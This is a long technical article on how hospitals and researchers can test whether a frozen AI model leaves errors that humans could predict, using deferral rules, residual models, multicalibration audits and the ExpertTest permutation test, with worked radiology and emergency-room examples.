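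The first step is easy to get partly wrong. Montreuil and colleagues also tested their decoupled surrogate on photographs labelled by real people, using a network frozen except for a new output stage. With ten annotators, the classifier's accuracy still ranged from 7.7% to 89.2% depending on the surrogate, so training the output stage evidently changed the classifier's answers, which a probe must leave unchanged.

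Reusing the model's training cases in the second step would make the model look more accurate than it is on new cases, so the rule would learn to defer too rarely. The radiologist also has to answer every case without seeing the model's output. If the hospital records her answers only on the films it already sends her, it can't tell how she would have done on the rest.

For the fourth step, researchers can restrict an existing surrogate to a fixed model, as *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) does with two of the best-known surrogates. A simpler method works if asking the human adds no loss and answers are either right or wrong. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that the rule then only has to learn from cases where exactly one of the model and the human is right, because in all other cases the loss is the same whoever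 answers. Learning the rule becomes an ordinary yes-or-no classification problem of predicting which of the two is right.

In the example with 10,000 questions, the model is weak on a recognisable group of 500, and the human's errors are independent of the model's. Exactly one of them is right on 2,600 questions, of which 220 are in the weak group. The human is right on 160 of those 220 (73%) and on 640 of the other 2,380 (27%). A classifier that can tell which questions are in the group can learn from these proportions to hand over the 500 and keep the rest. If the classifier also has to save the human's time, the questions where both are right or both are wrong matter too, because handing them over wastes that time.

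Suppose the hospital then applies this rule to 10,000 held-out questions with the same proportions. The gain is again one percentage point, with a standard error of about 0.15 points and a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.3. With 1,000 held-out questions, the standard error is about 0.47 points, and a test at the 5% level would miss the gain more than 40% of the time, even though the rule is the best one available.

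The gain can also be measured on the deferred cases alone, where in this example it is 100 out of 500, or 20 points. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) estimates this gain for several datasets. On one set of X-rays, with the model keeping about 80% of cases, deferral raised accuracy on the deferred cases by about 21 points (p-value about 4 in a billion), or roughly four points over all cases. On another dataset, the system's accuracy also rose with deferral, but the effects on the deferred cases were only 7 and 10 points, with p-values of 0.047 and 0.036, and the researchers did not count them as significant. If they had reported only the rise in accuracy, deferral would have looked like a success on that dataset.

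### Why calibrated forecasts are not enough

Most of the effort in the probe goes into collecting the human's answer, the model's output and the outcome on the same cases. The theorem of Peng and colleagues rules out any general guarantee for an alternative that takes much less work, which is to check separately that each party is calibrated and then use a fixed method such as following whichever is more confident.

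The theorem covers every fixed strategy for turning the parties' probabilities into a yes-or-no answer, including rounding the average, taking a majority vote and following the most confident party. No such strategy that actually uses both the human and the model is guaranteed to match even the weaker of the two.

Their proof builds a set of cases on which a given strategy fails. The table shows the same construction for 640 films, where the strategy is to follow whichever party is more confident.

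| Films | Truth | Human's forecast | Model's forecast | Strategy's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | healthy | 0.9 | 0.4 | collapsed (wrong) |
| 270 | collapsed | 0.9 | 1 | collapsed |
| 20 | collapsed | 1 | 0.4 | collapsed |
| 30 | healthy | 0.4 | 0.9 | collapsed (wrong) |
| 270 | collapsed | 1 | 0.9 | collapsed |
| 20 | collapsed | 0.4 | 1 | collapsed |

Both parties are calibrated. The human gives a 0.9 probability of a collapsed lung to 300 films, of which 270 show one, and 0.4 to 50 films, of which 20 do. She is always right when she gives 1. The same is true of the model. Each makes 50 errors by rounding their own forecasts. The strategy makes 60, as does rounding the average of the two forecasts.

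The films can also be arranged differently without changing either party's separate record. In this second arrangement, both parties give 0.9 to 30 of the healthy films and 0.4 to the other 30. On another 40 films, one party gives 0.9 and the other 0.4, with each party giving the higher forecast on 20, and all 40 show a collapsed lung. On each remaining film, at least one party is certain. Each party alone still makes 50 errors, but following the more confident one now results in only 30. Each party's accuracy and calibration are the same in both arrangements, but following the more confident party is worse than relying on either alone in the first arrangement and better in the second. To find out which arrangement it has, the hospital needs data that record both forecasts and the outcome for the same film.

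With such data, the first arrangement is also easy to exploit. There, a film is always healthy when one party forecasts 0.9 and the other 0.4, so a rule that sees both forecasts can avoid every error. If a rule sees only the model's forecast and hands the film to the human whenever that forecast is 0.9, the pair makes 20 errors instead of the 50 the model makes alone.

Peng and colleagues identify two ways that other methods avoid their result. Some assume that the parties' errors are independent, which nobody can ensure for a radiologist and a model looking at the same film. The others, including learning to defer, learn how the parties' predictions relate to each other and to the outcome. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also finds that accuracy alone doesn't guarantee a gain from collaboration, because the gain depends on how the human's and the model's errors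 are correlated. In its tests on real forecasting questions, current models did not meet the conditions for a gain, and prompting them to make different errors from humans helped little.

The theorem depends on scoring by accuracy. Under squared error, the average of two forecasts is always at least as good as the worse one, so a hospital that uses the Brier score can get this guarantee by averaging, without joint data. The average can still be worse than the model alone, which is the baseline that matters for a probe.

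The theorem makes an exception for a party that is completely certain. Peng and colleagues use this exception to suggest that one party make the decisions and the other override only obvious mistakes. Suppose the radiologist knows from the patient's notes that a surgeon removed the lung that the model labels as collapsed. She can correct the model without data on how her errors relate to its errors.

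A probe can easily miss corrections like this one. The training set may contain only a few of them, and the rule's inputs may not include the information that makes her certain, so the rule can't identify which films to send her. The model would then not be efficient relative to her, even if the rule gained nothing on held-out films. But her track record can't show that her certainty is justified. If she has been certain 100 times and right every time, her true error rate when she is certain could still be as high as about 3%. The hospital needs some other reason to trust her, such as the surgeon's notes.

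## Residual models: predicting the AI's error from what the human can see

A deferral rule can only choose between the model's answer and the human's, so it can't help when both give the same wrong answer. A residual model can produce an answer that neither gave. It also needs less data, because for each past case it requires the model's output, the outcome and whatever the human could see, but not the human's own answer.

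### The gain from predicting the residual

The residual R is Y − f, and Z is the set of features that the human can see before she learns the outcome. Z can include private information only if somebody has recorded it. The probe fits a second model, g, to predict R from Z, and tests the corrected output f + g(Z) on held-out cases.

Let b(Z) be the average residual over all cases with the same Z. This is the predictable part of the residual. What remains, R − b(Z), averages zero for every value of Z, so it is uncorrelated with b(Z), and the mean square of R splits into two parts:

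mean of R² = mean of b(Z)² + mean of (R − b(Z))².

The left side is the squared error of the model alone, and the last term is the squared error after someone adds b(Z) to every output. The best possible correction therefore lowers the squared error by the mean of b(Z)². For the thousand films the model gives 0.3, b(Z) is +0.2 for bedside films and −0.2 for upright ones. The mean of its square is 0.04, so the squared error falls from 0.21 to 0.17.

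The hospital can only estimate b(Z), and errors in the estimate reduce the gain:

gain from g = mean of b(Z)² − mean of (g(Z) − b(Z))².

Suppose the hospital trains g on ten films of each type. The average residual in each sample differs from the true average by chance, which adds about 0.017 to the squared error, so the expected gain is 0.023 instead of 0.04. If film type had nothing to do with the model's errors, the same procedure would make the predictions worse by about 0.021 on average. Worse predictions on held-out films therefore don't show that Z is uninformative, since the hospital may have had too few films to learn from.

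Z must contain only what the human knows when deciding whether to rely on the AI. If the records include physiotherapy that a doctor ordered after diagnosing the collapsed lung, a residual model will use it to predict the AI's errors very well, but nobody will be able to do the same for a new patient who hasn't been diagnosed yet.

### A biased model that deferral cannot improve

Suppose a model estimates how many days each patient will stay in hospital. Its estimates are 2 days too high on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 1 day, so its mean squared error is 2² + 1² = 5. A nurse's estimates are right on average, but her errors have a standard deviation of 5 days, so her mean squared error is 25. Nothing about a patient indicates whether the model's estimate or the nurse's will be better or worse than usual.

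Then d(X), the model's average loss minus the nurse's, is 5 − 25 = −20 for every patient. So the best deferral rule never defers, and its gain is zero no matter how many records the hospital collects.

But if the nurse has noticed that patients tend to leave two days before the model's predicted date, she can subtract 2 from every estimate, which reduces the mean squared error from 5 to 1. The gain of 4 is the square of the bias, as in the formula with b(Z) = −2 for everyone. She can do this even if she is bad at estimating stays. After ten discharges, the average residual has a standard error of about 0.3 days, so a bias of 2 days is easy to detect. The model is therefore not efficient relative to her, even though the deferral probe gives a null result.

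Averaging the two sets of estimates doesn't reveal the bias either. If the errors are independent, the plain average has a mean squared error of 7.5, which is worse than the model alone. The best weighted average puts five sixths of the weight on the model and has an error of about 4.2. After someone subtracts the bias, the best weighted average has an error of 0.96, so the nurse's own estimates reduce the error by only another 0.04. Almost all of her value to the hospital comes from knowing the model's bias.

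A residual model with the right inputs would find this bias at once. It can also fail where deferral succeeds, as when the AI gives every bedside film 0.5 and only examining the patient would help. A hospital therefore needs both probes to tell whether its model is efficient relative to its staff.

### How economists test forecasts

Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed a test of this kind for economic forecasts in 1969. It fits a straight line that predicts past outcomes from the forecasts. An efficient forecast gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The hospital-stay model would give an intercept of −2 and a slope of 1, provided its errors don't vary with its estimates. Subtracting the forecast from both sides of the line's equation turns the test into a residual model whose only feature is the forecast.

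The slope shows an error that a constant correction would not fix. If the line has an intercept of 3 and a slope of 0.5, a forecast of 10 days should be corrected to 8, and a forecast of 2 days to 4. The model's estimates are too extreme, and a person who sees only its output could correct them.

Economists also add other information to the regression to see whether anything the forecaster could have known predicts the error. When that information is a rival's forecast, they call this a test of *forecast encompassing*. The test regresses the residual on the rival's forecast minus the model's. The coefficient is the weight the rival's forecast should get in a weighted average of the two. If it is zero, the model's forecast encompasses the rival's.

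For the nurse, the coefficient is 1/6 if the regression has no intercept and 1/26 if it has one. Without an intercept, only the coefficient can correct the bias, so it partly reflects her input pulling the estimates down. With an intercept, it measures only what her estimates add about individual patients.

A statistically significant bias in such a test can be too small to matter in practice. With a million films, the standard error is about 0.0005, so the test would firmly reject efficiency if the average bias were 0.002. Correcting that bias would lower the Brier score by only 0.000004. A probe should therefore report the size of the gain as well as a p-value.

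### Searching many groups and correcting each one

A regression tests only the features that someone thought to include. Algorithmic fairness researchers wanted a test that would cover very many groups, including overlapping ones that no one had named in advance. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced *multicalibration*, which requires a model's predictions to be calibrated, up to a small tolerance, within every group in a chosen collection. The collection might contain every group that some combination of four attributes can define.

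*Multiaccuracy* is a weaker condition that requires only that the average prediction in each group be close to the average outcome. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) state it in *Multiaccuracy* for any class of functions c that give each case a weight between −1 and 1. The model is multiaccurate if the mean of c(x) × (f(x) − y(x)) is at most α for every c in the class. This is almost the condition for epistemic efficiency, but it uses a chosen class of functions instead of the rules that the radiologist could find, and it allows a bias of up to α.

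Multicalibration matters when the human can see the model's output. Suppose half of 500 bedside films show a collapsed lung, and the model gives 0.8 to a random half of the films and 0.2 to the rest. The average prediction is 0.5, so the model is multiaccurate for this group. But the 0.8 predictions are on average 0.3 too high and the 0.2 predictions are 0.3 too low, and a radiologist who sees the output can predict both errors. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) measures such failures by adding up the absolute bias that an auditor finds at each output value. The multicalibration error is the largest total that any auditor in the class can reach. Here, an auditor that weights all the films equally gets a total of 0.3, because each output value covers half the films and contributes 0.15.

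After finding the biased groups, the method corrects the model for each one. The simplest algorithm in Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, which achieves accuracy on average in each group, compares a group's average prediction with its average outcome. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, it shifts every prediction in the group by the difference. It goes through the groups repeatedly until none needs a correction. It starts by giving everyone a probability of one half, but a probe would start from the frozen model's outputs.

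The repetition is necessary because groups overlap. Suppose a second hospital has 1,000 films, and the model again gives 0.3 to all of them. Half of the films show a chest drain. Whether bedside or upright, a film has a 50% chance of showing a collapsed lung if it shows a drain and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Film type still looks informative because most bedside patients have drains. The auditor can check four groups (bedside, upright, drain and no drain) with a tolerance of 0.05.

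| | Bedside, drain (400 films) | Bedside, no drain (100) | Upright, drain (100) | Upright, no drain (400) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.210 |
| After correcting by film type | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.196 |
| After correcting by drain | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.179 |
| After correcting by film type again | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.173 |
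| True frequency | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.170 |

The auditor happens to check film type first and raises the bedside predictions by 0.12. This helps on average, but film type is the wrong explanation for the error. Correcting for drains then leaves the bedside predictions too high, so the next round removes 0.077 of the 0.12. After that, every group's average prediction is within 0.05 of its true average, and the algorithm stops.

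The algorithm has to stop eventually, because every correction lowers the squared error by at least a fixed amount. By the gain formula, moving a group's predictions by δ towards the right average lowers the mean squared error by δ² times the group's share of the cases. In the example, δ is always more than 0.05 and each group contains half of the films, so each correction lowers the Brier score by more than 0.00125. The score began at 0.21 and can't go below zero, so there can be no more than 168 corrections. The algorithm made six, two in each round.

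Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove the general version, which covers an auditor who has only estimates of the averages. The number of corrections is at most proportional to 1/(α²γ), where α is the tolerance and γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Halving the tolerance can therefore make the search four times as long.

### Efficient relative to the auditor's class

When the search in the example stops, the model still assigns a 0.22 probability of a collapsed lung to bedside films without a drain, although only 10% of them show one. A radiologist who looks at both features together could predict that overestimate, but the auditor couldn't because each of its groups depended on only one feature. The corrected model is therefore efficient, up to the tolerance, relative to anyone who uses only the rules in the auditor's class, but it may not be efficient relative to anyone else.

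A larger class helps, but it can't include every conceivable group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that including them all would require perfect predictions, which nobody can learn from a small sample. They also prove that finding the biased groups in a class is, in general, as hard as finding a rule that does slightly better than chance on noisy labels, a problem computer scientists consider very difficult. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), which studies a method that adds one correction after another, likewise concludes that the final predictor is multicalibrated over some class of functions, which can't be assumed to be the whole space.

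Kim and colleagues ran this kind of search on a network they had trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities to classify faces as male or female. Their auditor was a linear regression that predicted a measure of the network's error from a compressed description of each photograph. They fitted it to 855 labelled photographs with a balanced mix of genders and skin colours, but did not give it skin colour as a feature. After five rounds of corrections, the network's error rate on 415 other people fell from 9.9% to 3.9%, and from 39.8% to 12.5% among dark-skinned women.

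The corrected model passed the audit but still made errors that another method could remove using the same data. When Kim and colleagues retrained the last two layers of the original network on the audit photographs, the error rate fell to 2.2%. Among 415 people, that is about 9 errors instead of 16, so the difference could partly be luck, but most groups had a lower error rate after retraining.

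Correcting a model can also make it worse for some people. On a second set of photographs, 79% of which were of men, the correction lowered the error rate for women from 23.1% to 11.3% but raised it for men from 0.7% to 3.2%. The overall rate fell from 5.4% to 4.1%. Kim and colleagues prove a "do-no-harm" property, but it allows a group's error rate to reach three times its original value plus a tolerance. A hospital that adopts a correction because it lowers the average loss should check how it affects the patients for whom the model was already doing well.

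A logical inductor, an algorithm that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described in 2016, meets a similar condition against a far larger class. It assigns prices, which work as probabilities, to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. No trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. A trader may still profit for a while, since the guarantee concerns the long run. The guarantee also depends on the algorithm continually revising its prices. A frozen model doesn't revise anything, and an audit protects it only against the rules in the class the auditors chose.

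### Predicting how wrong the model will be

A radiologist who can reliably sense that a probability is wrong can often also tell whether it is too high or too low. An algorithm can make the same kind of prediction by estimating the model's loss on each case. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) show in *When does a predictor know its own loss?* that, for a yes-or-no outcome, predicting the loss is nearly the same task as finding a bias in the model's probabilities.

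A probability implies its own expected loss. If a model gives p and p is right, its squared error averages p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when p is 0.9. The squared error on a single case is always

(y − p)² = p(1 − p) + (y − p) × (1 − 2p).

The last term is the residual multiplied by 1 − 2p, which depends only on the output p. For films with the same output, subtracting p(1 − p) from the predicted squared error and dividing by 1 − 2p therefore gives the average residual, which is the correction to make to p.

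The exception is an output of 0.5, where 1 − 2p is zero and the squared error is 0.25 whatever the outcome, so even someone who predicts losses perfectly learns nothing about whether those outputs are biased. Gollakota and colleagues call such outputs blind spots and suggest repeating the audit with several loss functions that have different blind spots.

A loss predictor's *advantage* is how much its squared error in predicting the loss falls below that of the model's own estimate. An advantage of 0.02 implies that some weighting of the cases shows a bias of at least 0.01. Conversely, a suitable weighting that shows a bias of 0.1 can be turned into a loss predictor with an advantage of at least 0.01. A hospital can therefore audit the model easily by training any standard regression to predict the model's squared error and checking on held-out films whether it is more accurate than the model's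 own estimate, p(1 − p).

Gollakota and colleagues tried this on credit default and bank marketing data, with six kinds of model and four kinds of loss predictor. The loss predictors had a larger advantage when the model was worse calibrated on subgroups of customers. They had almost no advantage, even within subgroups, over logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were all well calibrated. These models were close to efficient relative to a regression given the same features. The experiment did not include a person who knew something about the customers that wasn't in the data.

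### Whose ability the probe measures

A residual model can succeed by using a pattern that no person has noticed. Suppose it finds that the X-ray model overestimates whenever a weighted sum of several thousand pixels is large, because one scanner leaves a faint texture on its films. The radiologist sees the same pixels, but she can't predict the errors without a computer, even if told about the pattern. If the residual model finds instead that the X-ray model is 0.2 too low on bedside films, she can apply the correction in her head once she is told. In both cases the X-ray model is inefficient relative to the radiologist with the software, but neither result shows that she would have found the error by herself.

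A residual model can also miss errors that the human notices. She may have learned from three films in a thousand that a certain kind of surgical clip confuses the AI, but three are too few for a regression to learn from. Or she may react to the way the patient is breathing, which nobody records. Gollakota and colleagues distinguish auditors that have access only to the model's output, those that also have its inputs, and those that have some further description of the case. If the description comes from inside the model, an auditor with enough computing power could reconstruct it from the inputs. If it comes from a human expert, it may contain information that no amount of computing could recover from them. They give the example of a hospital using a model trained elsewhere to read X-rays. The hospital has little computing power but does have doctors' observations and patients' histories,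 and a simple rule based on those may find errors that a complex audit of the X-rays would miss.

The choice of features can change the result even when all of them come from the same photographs. When the auditor in the face experiment used the second-to-last layer of the original network, the error rate for dark-skinned women fell to 17.0%, compared with 12.5% when it used the separate compressed description.

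The class of functions can represent either the models that would be feasible to build or the limits of the expert's own reasoning, as Alur and colleagues note in their work on groups of cases that no model in a given class can tell apart. If it represents feasible models, an expert who adds something may have extra information or may be using a rule outside the class. If it includes every rule the expert could compute, she must have extra information.

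A hospital that wants to separate these abilities could run the probe three times on the same held-out films. The first residual model gets every recorded feature and can be as complex as the data allow. The second can use only features that the radiologist can name, in rules short enough for her to remember. In the third run, the radiologist works without a residual model and writes down, before each diagnosis, how much she would raise or lower the AI's output. If only the complex model improves the predictions, the hospital needs software rather than training for its staff. If the short rules improve them but her own corrections don't, the hospital can improve its readings by teaching her the rules. If only her own corrections improve them, she is using something that is missing from the records or from the rules that the algorithms could learn.

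Applying her written corrections directly shows whether she could safely adjust the outputs herself, while regressing the residual on them shows whether she knows anything about the errors. Suppose she is right about the direction for every film in the original thousand but always doubles the size, writing +0.4 for bedside films and −0.4 for upright ones. Applying these corrections gives no gain, because the predictions end up as far from the truth as they began. If the hospital regresses the residual on her corrections, using separate training films, the coefficient will be about one half. Halving the corrections then recovers the whole gain of 0.04.

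### Whether the AI system would already have corrected the error

Someone might object that a sufficiently capable AI system would leave nothing for a residual model to find. A commenter on Arbital's page about efficiency sets out the argument for a superintelligence, with two premises:

1. *Self-correction.* An AI system will not knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias that it knew about.
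2. *Self-prediction.* A superintelligence is, by definition, better than humans at predicting the residual errors of its own predictions.

If humans could predict some residual error of a superintelligence, the superintelligence could predict it too (by self-prediction) and would already have removed the bias (by self-correction). Therefore no such error can exist, and a superintelligence is efficient at every task.

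Self-correction assumes that the system's objective matches what the human means by accuracy. Suppose a hospital-stay model was trained to minimise absolute error, and that 60% of patients with a certain illness stay 2 days while the other 40% stay 12. The model's best estimate is then the median, 2 days. The average stay is 6 days, so anybody can predict that the residual will average +4, and changing the estimate to 6 would reduce the mean squared error from 40 to 24. However capable the model is, its training would not favour this change, because it would increase the loss that the developers chose. The argument would therefore apply only to errors under the system's own objective.

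Even with the right objective, a frozen model can't learn from its errors after training. During training, if a network minimises squared error and its residual is correlated with a correction it could represent, adding a little of that correction would lower the loss, so training isn't finished. A fully trained network therefore has no predictable errors of the kinds it could represent, on cases like those in its training data. Gollakota and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about networks that output both a prediction and its expected loss. If the second output estimates the loss much better than the estimate implied by the prediction itself, the prediction isn't optimal. But this guarantee no longer holds if the hospital buys a new scanner or its patients change.

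In the face experiment, the error rate for dark-skinned women still fell from 39.8% to 13.6% when the auditor used only features from the last layer of the original network. The frozen network was therefore already computing features that could predict most of these errors, but it gave the wrong answers anyway. It lacked the auditor's 855 labelled photographs, which showed what those features meant for people who were rare in its training data. Even a known error can go uncorrected, and Arbital notes that companies often persist for years in mistakes that many market participants have recognised, because those people can't profit by correcting them.

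The argument fails if "better" in the self-prediction premise means better on average, because a system can predict its own errors more accurately than a person does overall and still miss one that she can predict. The X-ray model may be excellent at identifying ambiguous films but unable to tell that bedside films are different. For the argument to work, the system has to be able to predict every error that any human can predict. One can define a superintelligence so that this is true, but then the definition already contains most of the conclusion. Whether it is true of a frozen model has to be tested, and a residual model is a way to test it. In the experiments of Gollakota and colleagues, an ordinary regression predicted the losses of the poorly calibrated models better than the models' own probabilities did.

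The premise also requires the system to have the human's information. Arbital's reason for expecting efficiency covers only reasoning, because a superintelligence could repeat a person's thought process but could not reproduce an observation it never received. However well the X-ray model reasons about films, the argument could apply to it only if the hospital also gave it what the radiologist learns from patients, nurses and notes.

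## Testing whether human judgement adds information to the model's prediction

A residual model can't use what nobody has recorded, such as a patient's laboured breathing. But a radiologist who notices it may read the film differently, and the hospital can record her reading. Researchers can then combine her reading with the model's output and check whether the two together predict the outcome better than the output alone. If they do, her reading contains information about the model's errors, even if she is less accurate than the model and couldn't say what those errors are.

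### An inaccurate expert with useful information

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) describe an expert of this kind in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. The outcome is Y = X + U. The model predicts from X alone. The expert sees both X and U but reports only sign(X) + sign(U).

This example leaves out the random noise in the paper's version. Suppose X is equally likely to be −5, −1, 1 or 5, U is equally likely to be −1 or 1, and the outcome is X + U. The model's best prediction is X, which has a squared error of 1 on every case. The expert's answer is the sign of X plus U, so she is exactly right when X is −1 or 1 and off by 4 when X is −5 or 5. Her mean squared error is 8, and the best linear rescaling of her answers only lowers it to 6. But anyone with both X and her answer can predict the outcome perfectly, because subtracting the sign of X from her answer leaves U. A deferral rule can't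 combine X and her answer like this. The best one gives her the cases where X is −1 or 1 and leaves the rest to the model, which halves the model's mean squared error to 0.5.

Now suppose another expert ignores U and reports the sign of X plus some noise. She also does worse than the model, but her answers add no information to its prediction. Since nobody has recorded U, a test has to distinguish the two experts using only X, their answers and the outcomes.

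### How ExpertTest works

Alur and colleagues call their test ExpertTest. Its null hypothesis is that the human's answer m and the outcome Y are independent given the features x:

P(Y | x, m) = P(Y | x).

If the human's judgement adds no information beyond the patients' features, then among patients with identical features, those she calls ill are no more likely to be ill than those she calls healthy.

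The features x can be all of the model's inputs or just its output. If x is the inputs and the null hypothesis is false, no algorithm that uses only those inputs can fully replace the human. If x is the output, the result is about that particular model, which is what matters when probing a frozen system.

The test has four steps:

1. Choose L pairs of cases, so that the two cases in each pair have features as similar as possible.
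2. Compute the human's loss over all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the human's two answers and leave the outcomes where they are. Compute the loss again. Repeat this step K times, for example 1,000, always starting from the original answers.
4. The p-value is the share of the K shuffled datasets with a lower loss than the real one. A coin toss decides ties.

Suppose the model gives two chest films the same 0.3 probability of a collapsed lung, and the radiologist diagnoses a collapse in one but not the other. If her answers carry no information beyond the model's prediction, she was equally likely to have given them the other way round, so swapping them should help as often as it hurts. If swapping her answers within such pairs nearly always increases her loss, she must have been able to tell the films apart. The test doesn't require a model of how she decides.

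If the two cases in every pair have identical features, a test at the 5% level wrongly rejects the null hypothesis with probability at most 5% plus 1/(K + 1). If they are only similar, the human might give different answers because the features differ, and the bound gets weaker with each added pair. For example, if the true chance of the swapped arrangement is within 0.001 of one half in each of 100 pairs, the false rejection rate can rise by as much as 9.5 percentage points. Alur and colleagues prove that this problem disappears as the data grow, provided the human's answers change smoothly with the features. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because no test of conditional independence works in full generality.

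ExpertTest doesn't detect every predictable error. In the hospital-stay example, the model's bias of two days is the same for both patients in a pair, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If the nurse's own estimates were pure guesswork, ExpertTest would detect nothing, even though the model is not efficient relative to her.

### Physicians and a risk score in the emergency room

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to one of three hospitals with acute bleeding in the stomach or intestines between 2014 and 2018. An emergency physician decided whether to admit each patient. For this decision, hospitals often use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a sum from 0 to 23 based on nine characteristics such as blood pressure, haemoglobin and liver disease. Guidelines allow doctors to discharge patients who score 0 or 1.

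The researchers treated admission as a prediction that the patient would have an adverse outcome, which they defined as an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of discharge. About 42% of patients had an adverse outcome. The physicians admitted 86% of patients and were right in 55% of cases. A rule that admits everyone with a score above 7 was right in 79% of cases.

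The comparison is partly unfair to the physicians. They admitted about 99% of the patients who had an adverse outcome, while the more accurate rule would have admitted only 73%. A physician who thinks a missed bleed is much worse than an unnecessary night in hospital will deliberately accept many unnecessary admissions. Rules with lower thresholds are a better comparison. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would include 98% of the patients who had an adverse outcome and be correct in 60% of cases, which is still more accurate than the physicians.

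The table gives the results of ExpertTest for different numbers of pairs. A swap "raises" the loss if the physicians' real decisions were better than the swapped ones, and "lowers" it if they were worse.

| Pairs | Same nine characteristics: swaps that raise / lower the loss | p-value | Same score only: swaps that raise / lower the loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 / 1 | 0.061 | 4 / 0 | 0.043 |
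| 250 | 12 / 1 | 0.003 | 11 / 2 | 0.004 |
| 500 | 21 / 2 | <0.001 | 21 / 3 | <0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 / 2 | <0.001 | 36 / 3 | <0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 / 4 | <0.001 | 71 / 5 | <0.001 |

A swap changes the loss only if the physicians admitted one patient and discharged the other, and exactly one of the two had an adverse outcome. Of the 1,000 pairs with identical characteristics, 44 met both conditions, and in 42 of those the physicians had admitted the patient who had the adverse outcome. If their decisions added no information, they would be equally likely to have admitted either patient in each pair, and the chance of two or fewer mistakes would be about 6 in 100 billion. The published p-value is only "below 0.001" because the researchers shuffled the data 1,000 times, which can't produce a much smaller value.

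With 100 pairs, only six swaps change the loss. Five raise it and one lowers it, so random swapping does better than the physicians with probability 4/64, or 0.0625, counting half of the ties. This is close to the published 0.061. A hospital with 100 pairs would therefore have failed to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, although the physicians had the same information.

The result doesn't depend on how much worse a missed bleed is than an unnecessary admission. Swapping the decisions within a pair never changes the number of admissions, so it either adds one error of each kind or removes one of each kind.

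The physicians' decisions may have influenced the outcomes, which Alur and colleagues name as a general limitation of their method. An admitted patient might have a procedure that they would have done without if discharged, which makes the admission look correct. The researchers could also see readmissions only within the same hospital system, so a discharge would look correct if the patient was readmitted elsewhere. Both problems would exaggerate the physicians' skill. However, a different specialist usually decided on the procedure. About 34 of the 42 pairs would also have to be artefacts of these problems before the test stopped rejecting at the 5% level, which seems unlikely.

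The score is therefore not efficient relative to someone who also knows what the physicians decided. The data pool many physicians' decisions, so the test can't show which of them had the information or what it was. It could be private information that the score leaves out, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners, or a more exact value of a measurement such as blood pressure, which the score puts into a few bands.

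### Cases that no model in a class can tell apart

Exact matching barely works for a score with nine coarse inputs. A random 80% of these patients fall into 669 groups with identical characteristics, and most groups contain only a handful of people. Exact matching is impossible for chest X-rays, because no two are identical. The researchers could pair X-rays by the model's output alone, but the result would apply only to that model, and the radiologist's judgement might add nothing to the prediction of a slightly better one.

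In their later work on chest X-rays, Alur and colleagues chose a middle course. They start with a class of models, such as all the networks a hospital could realistically use, and look for groups of cases that none of these models can tell apart. A group is *α-indistinguishable* if, for every model f in the class,

|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α within the group.

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is zero when one gives no linear help in predicting the other. In an indistinguishable group with a small α, the output of any of the models gives almost no linear help in predicting the outcome.

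If the class contains only a few models, these groups are easy to find. The researcher puts cases in the same group if each model gives all of them the same output, since a constant has zero covariance with everything. For an infinite class, the researcher uses an algorithm that keeps improving a predictor until no model in the class can do noticeably better among cases with similar predictions, and those cases form the groups. This method is closely related to multicalibration.

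Within each group, the method ignores the models and fits a straight line that predicts the outcome from the human's answer m. The main theorem states that, for every model f in the class,

squared error of the line ≤ squared error of f − 4 × Cov(m, Y)² + 2α,

where every term is an average within the group and answers and outcomes lie between 0 and 1.

The squared error of a model f within a group is at least the variance of Y minus twice the covariance of f and Y. Since that covariance is at most α, f can reduce squared error by at most 2α compared with always predicting the group's average outcome. A line that predicts Y from the human's answers m reduces it by Cov(m, Y)² divided by the variance of m. Her answers lie between 0 and 1, so their variance is at most one quarter and the reduction is at least 4 × Cov(m, Y)². If her answers have no covariance with the outcome in some group, the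 line is flat there and the method's prediction doesn't depend on them.

A second theorem turns this into a test for classes of yes-or-no models. Suppose that in every group, the human's answer and the outcome are independent given the output of some model in the class. Then their covariance is at most √(α/2) in every group. With α = 0.002, a covariance above about 0.03 in any group shows that the human knows something about the outcome that no model in the class captures in that group.

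*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine et al., 2024) applied this method to the emergency-room patients. The model class was all regression trees with up to three levels. Such a tree asks up to three yes-or-no questions about a patient, such as whether the score is above 5, and predicts the average outcome of patients with the same answers. The researchers formed seven groups from 2,893 patients and checked them on the other 724. Within these groups, the physicians' decisions still correlated with the outcomes.

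Adding the physician's decision improved accuracy only slightly. On the 724 held-out patients, the mean squared error was 0.1442 when the prediction was each group's average outcome, and 0.1362 when it also used the physician's decision. The 95% intervals, 0.128 to 0.161 and 0.121 to 0.154, overlap heavily, and the researchers conclude that the physicians didn't significantly improve the predictions. Because both predictions are for the same patients, an interval for the difference in error would be narrower and a fairer test. Still, a hospital could run ExpertTest, reject the null hypothesis with near certainty, and then find a gain it can't distinguish from zero. The physicians admitted 86% of patients, so knowing that a patient was admitted adds little information about that patient.

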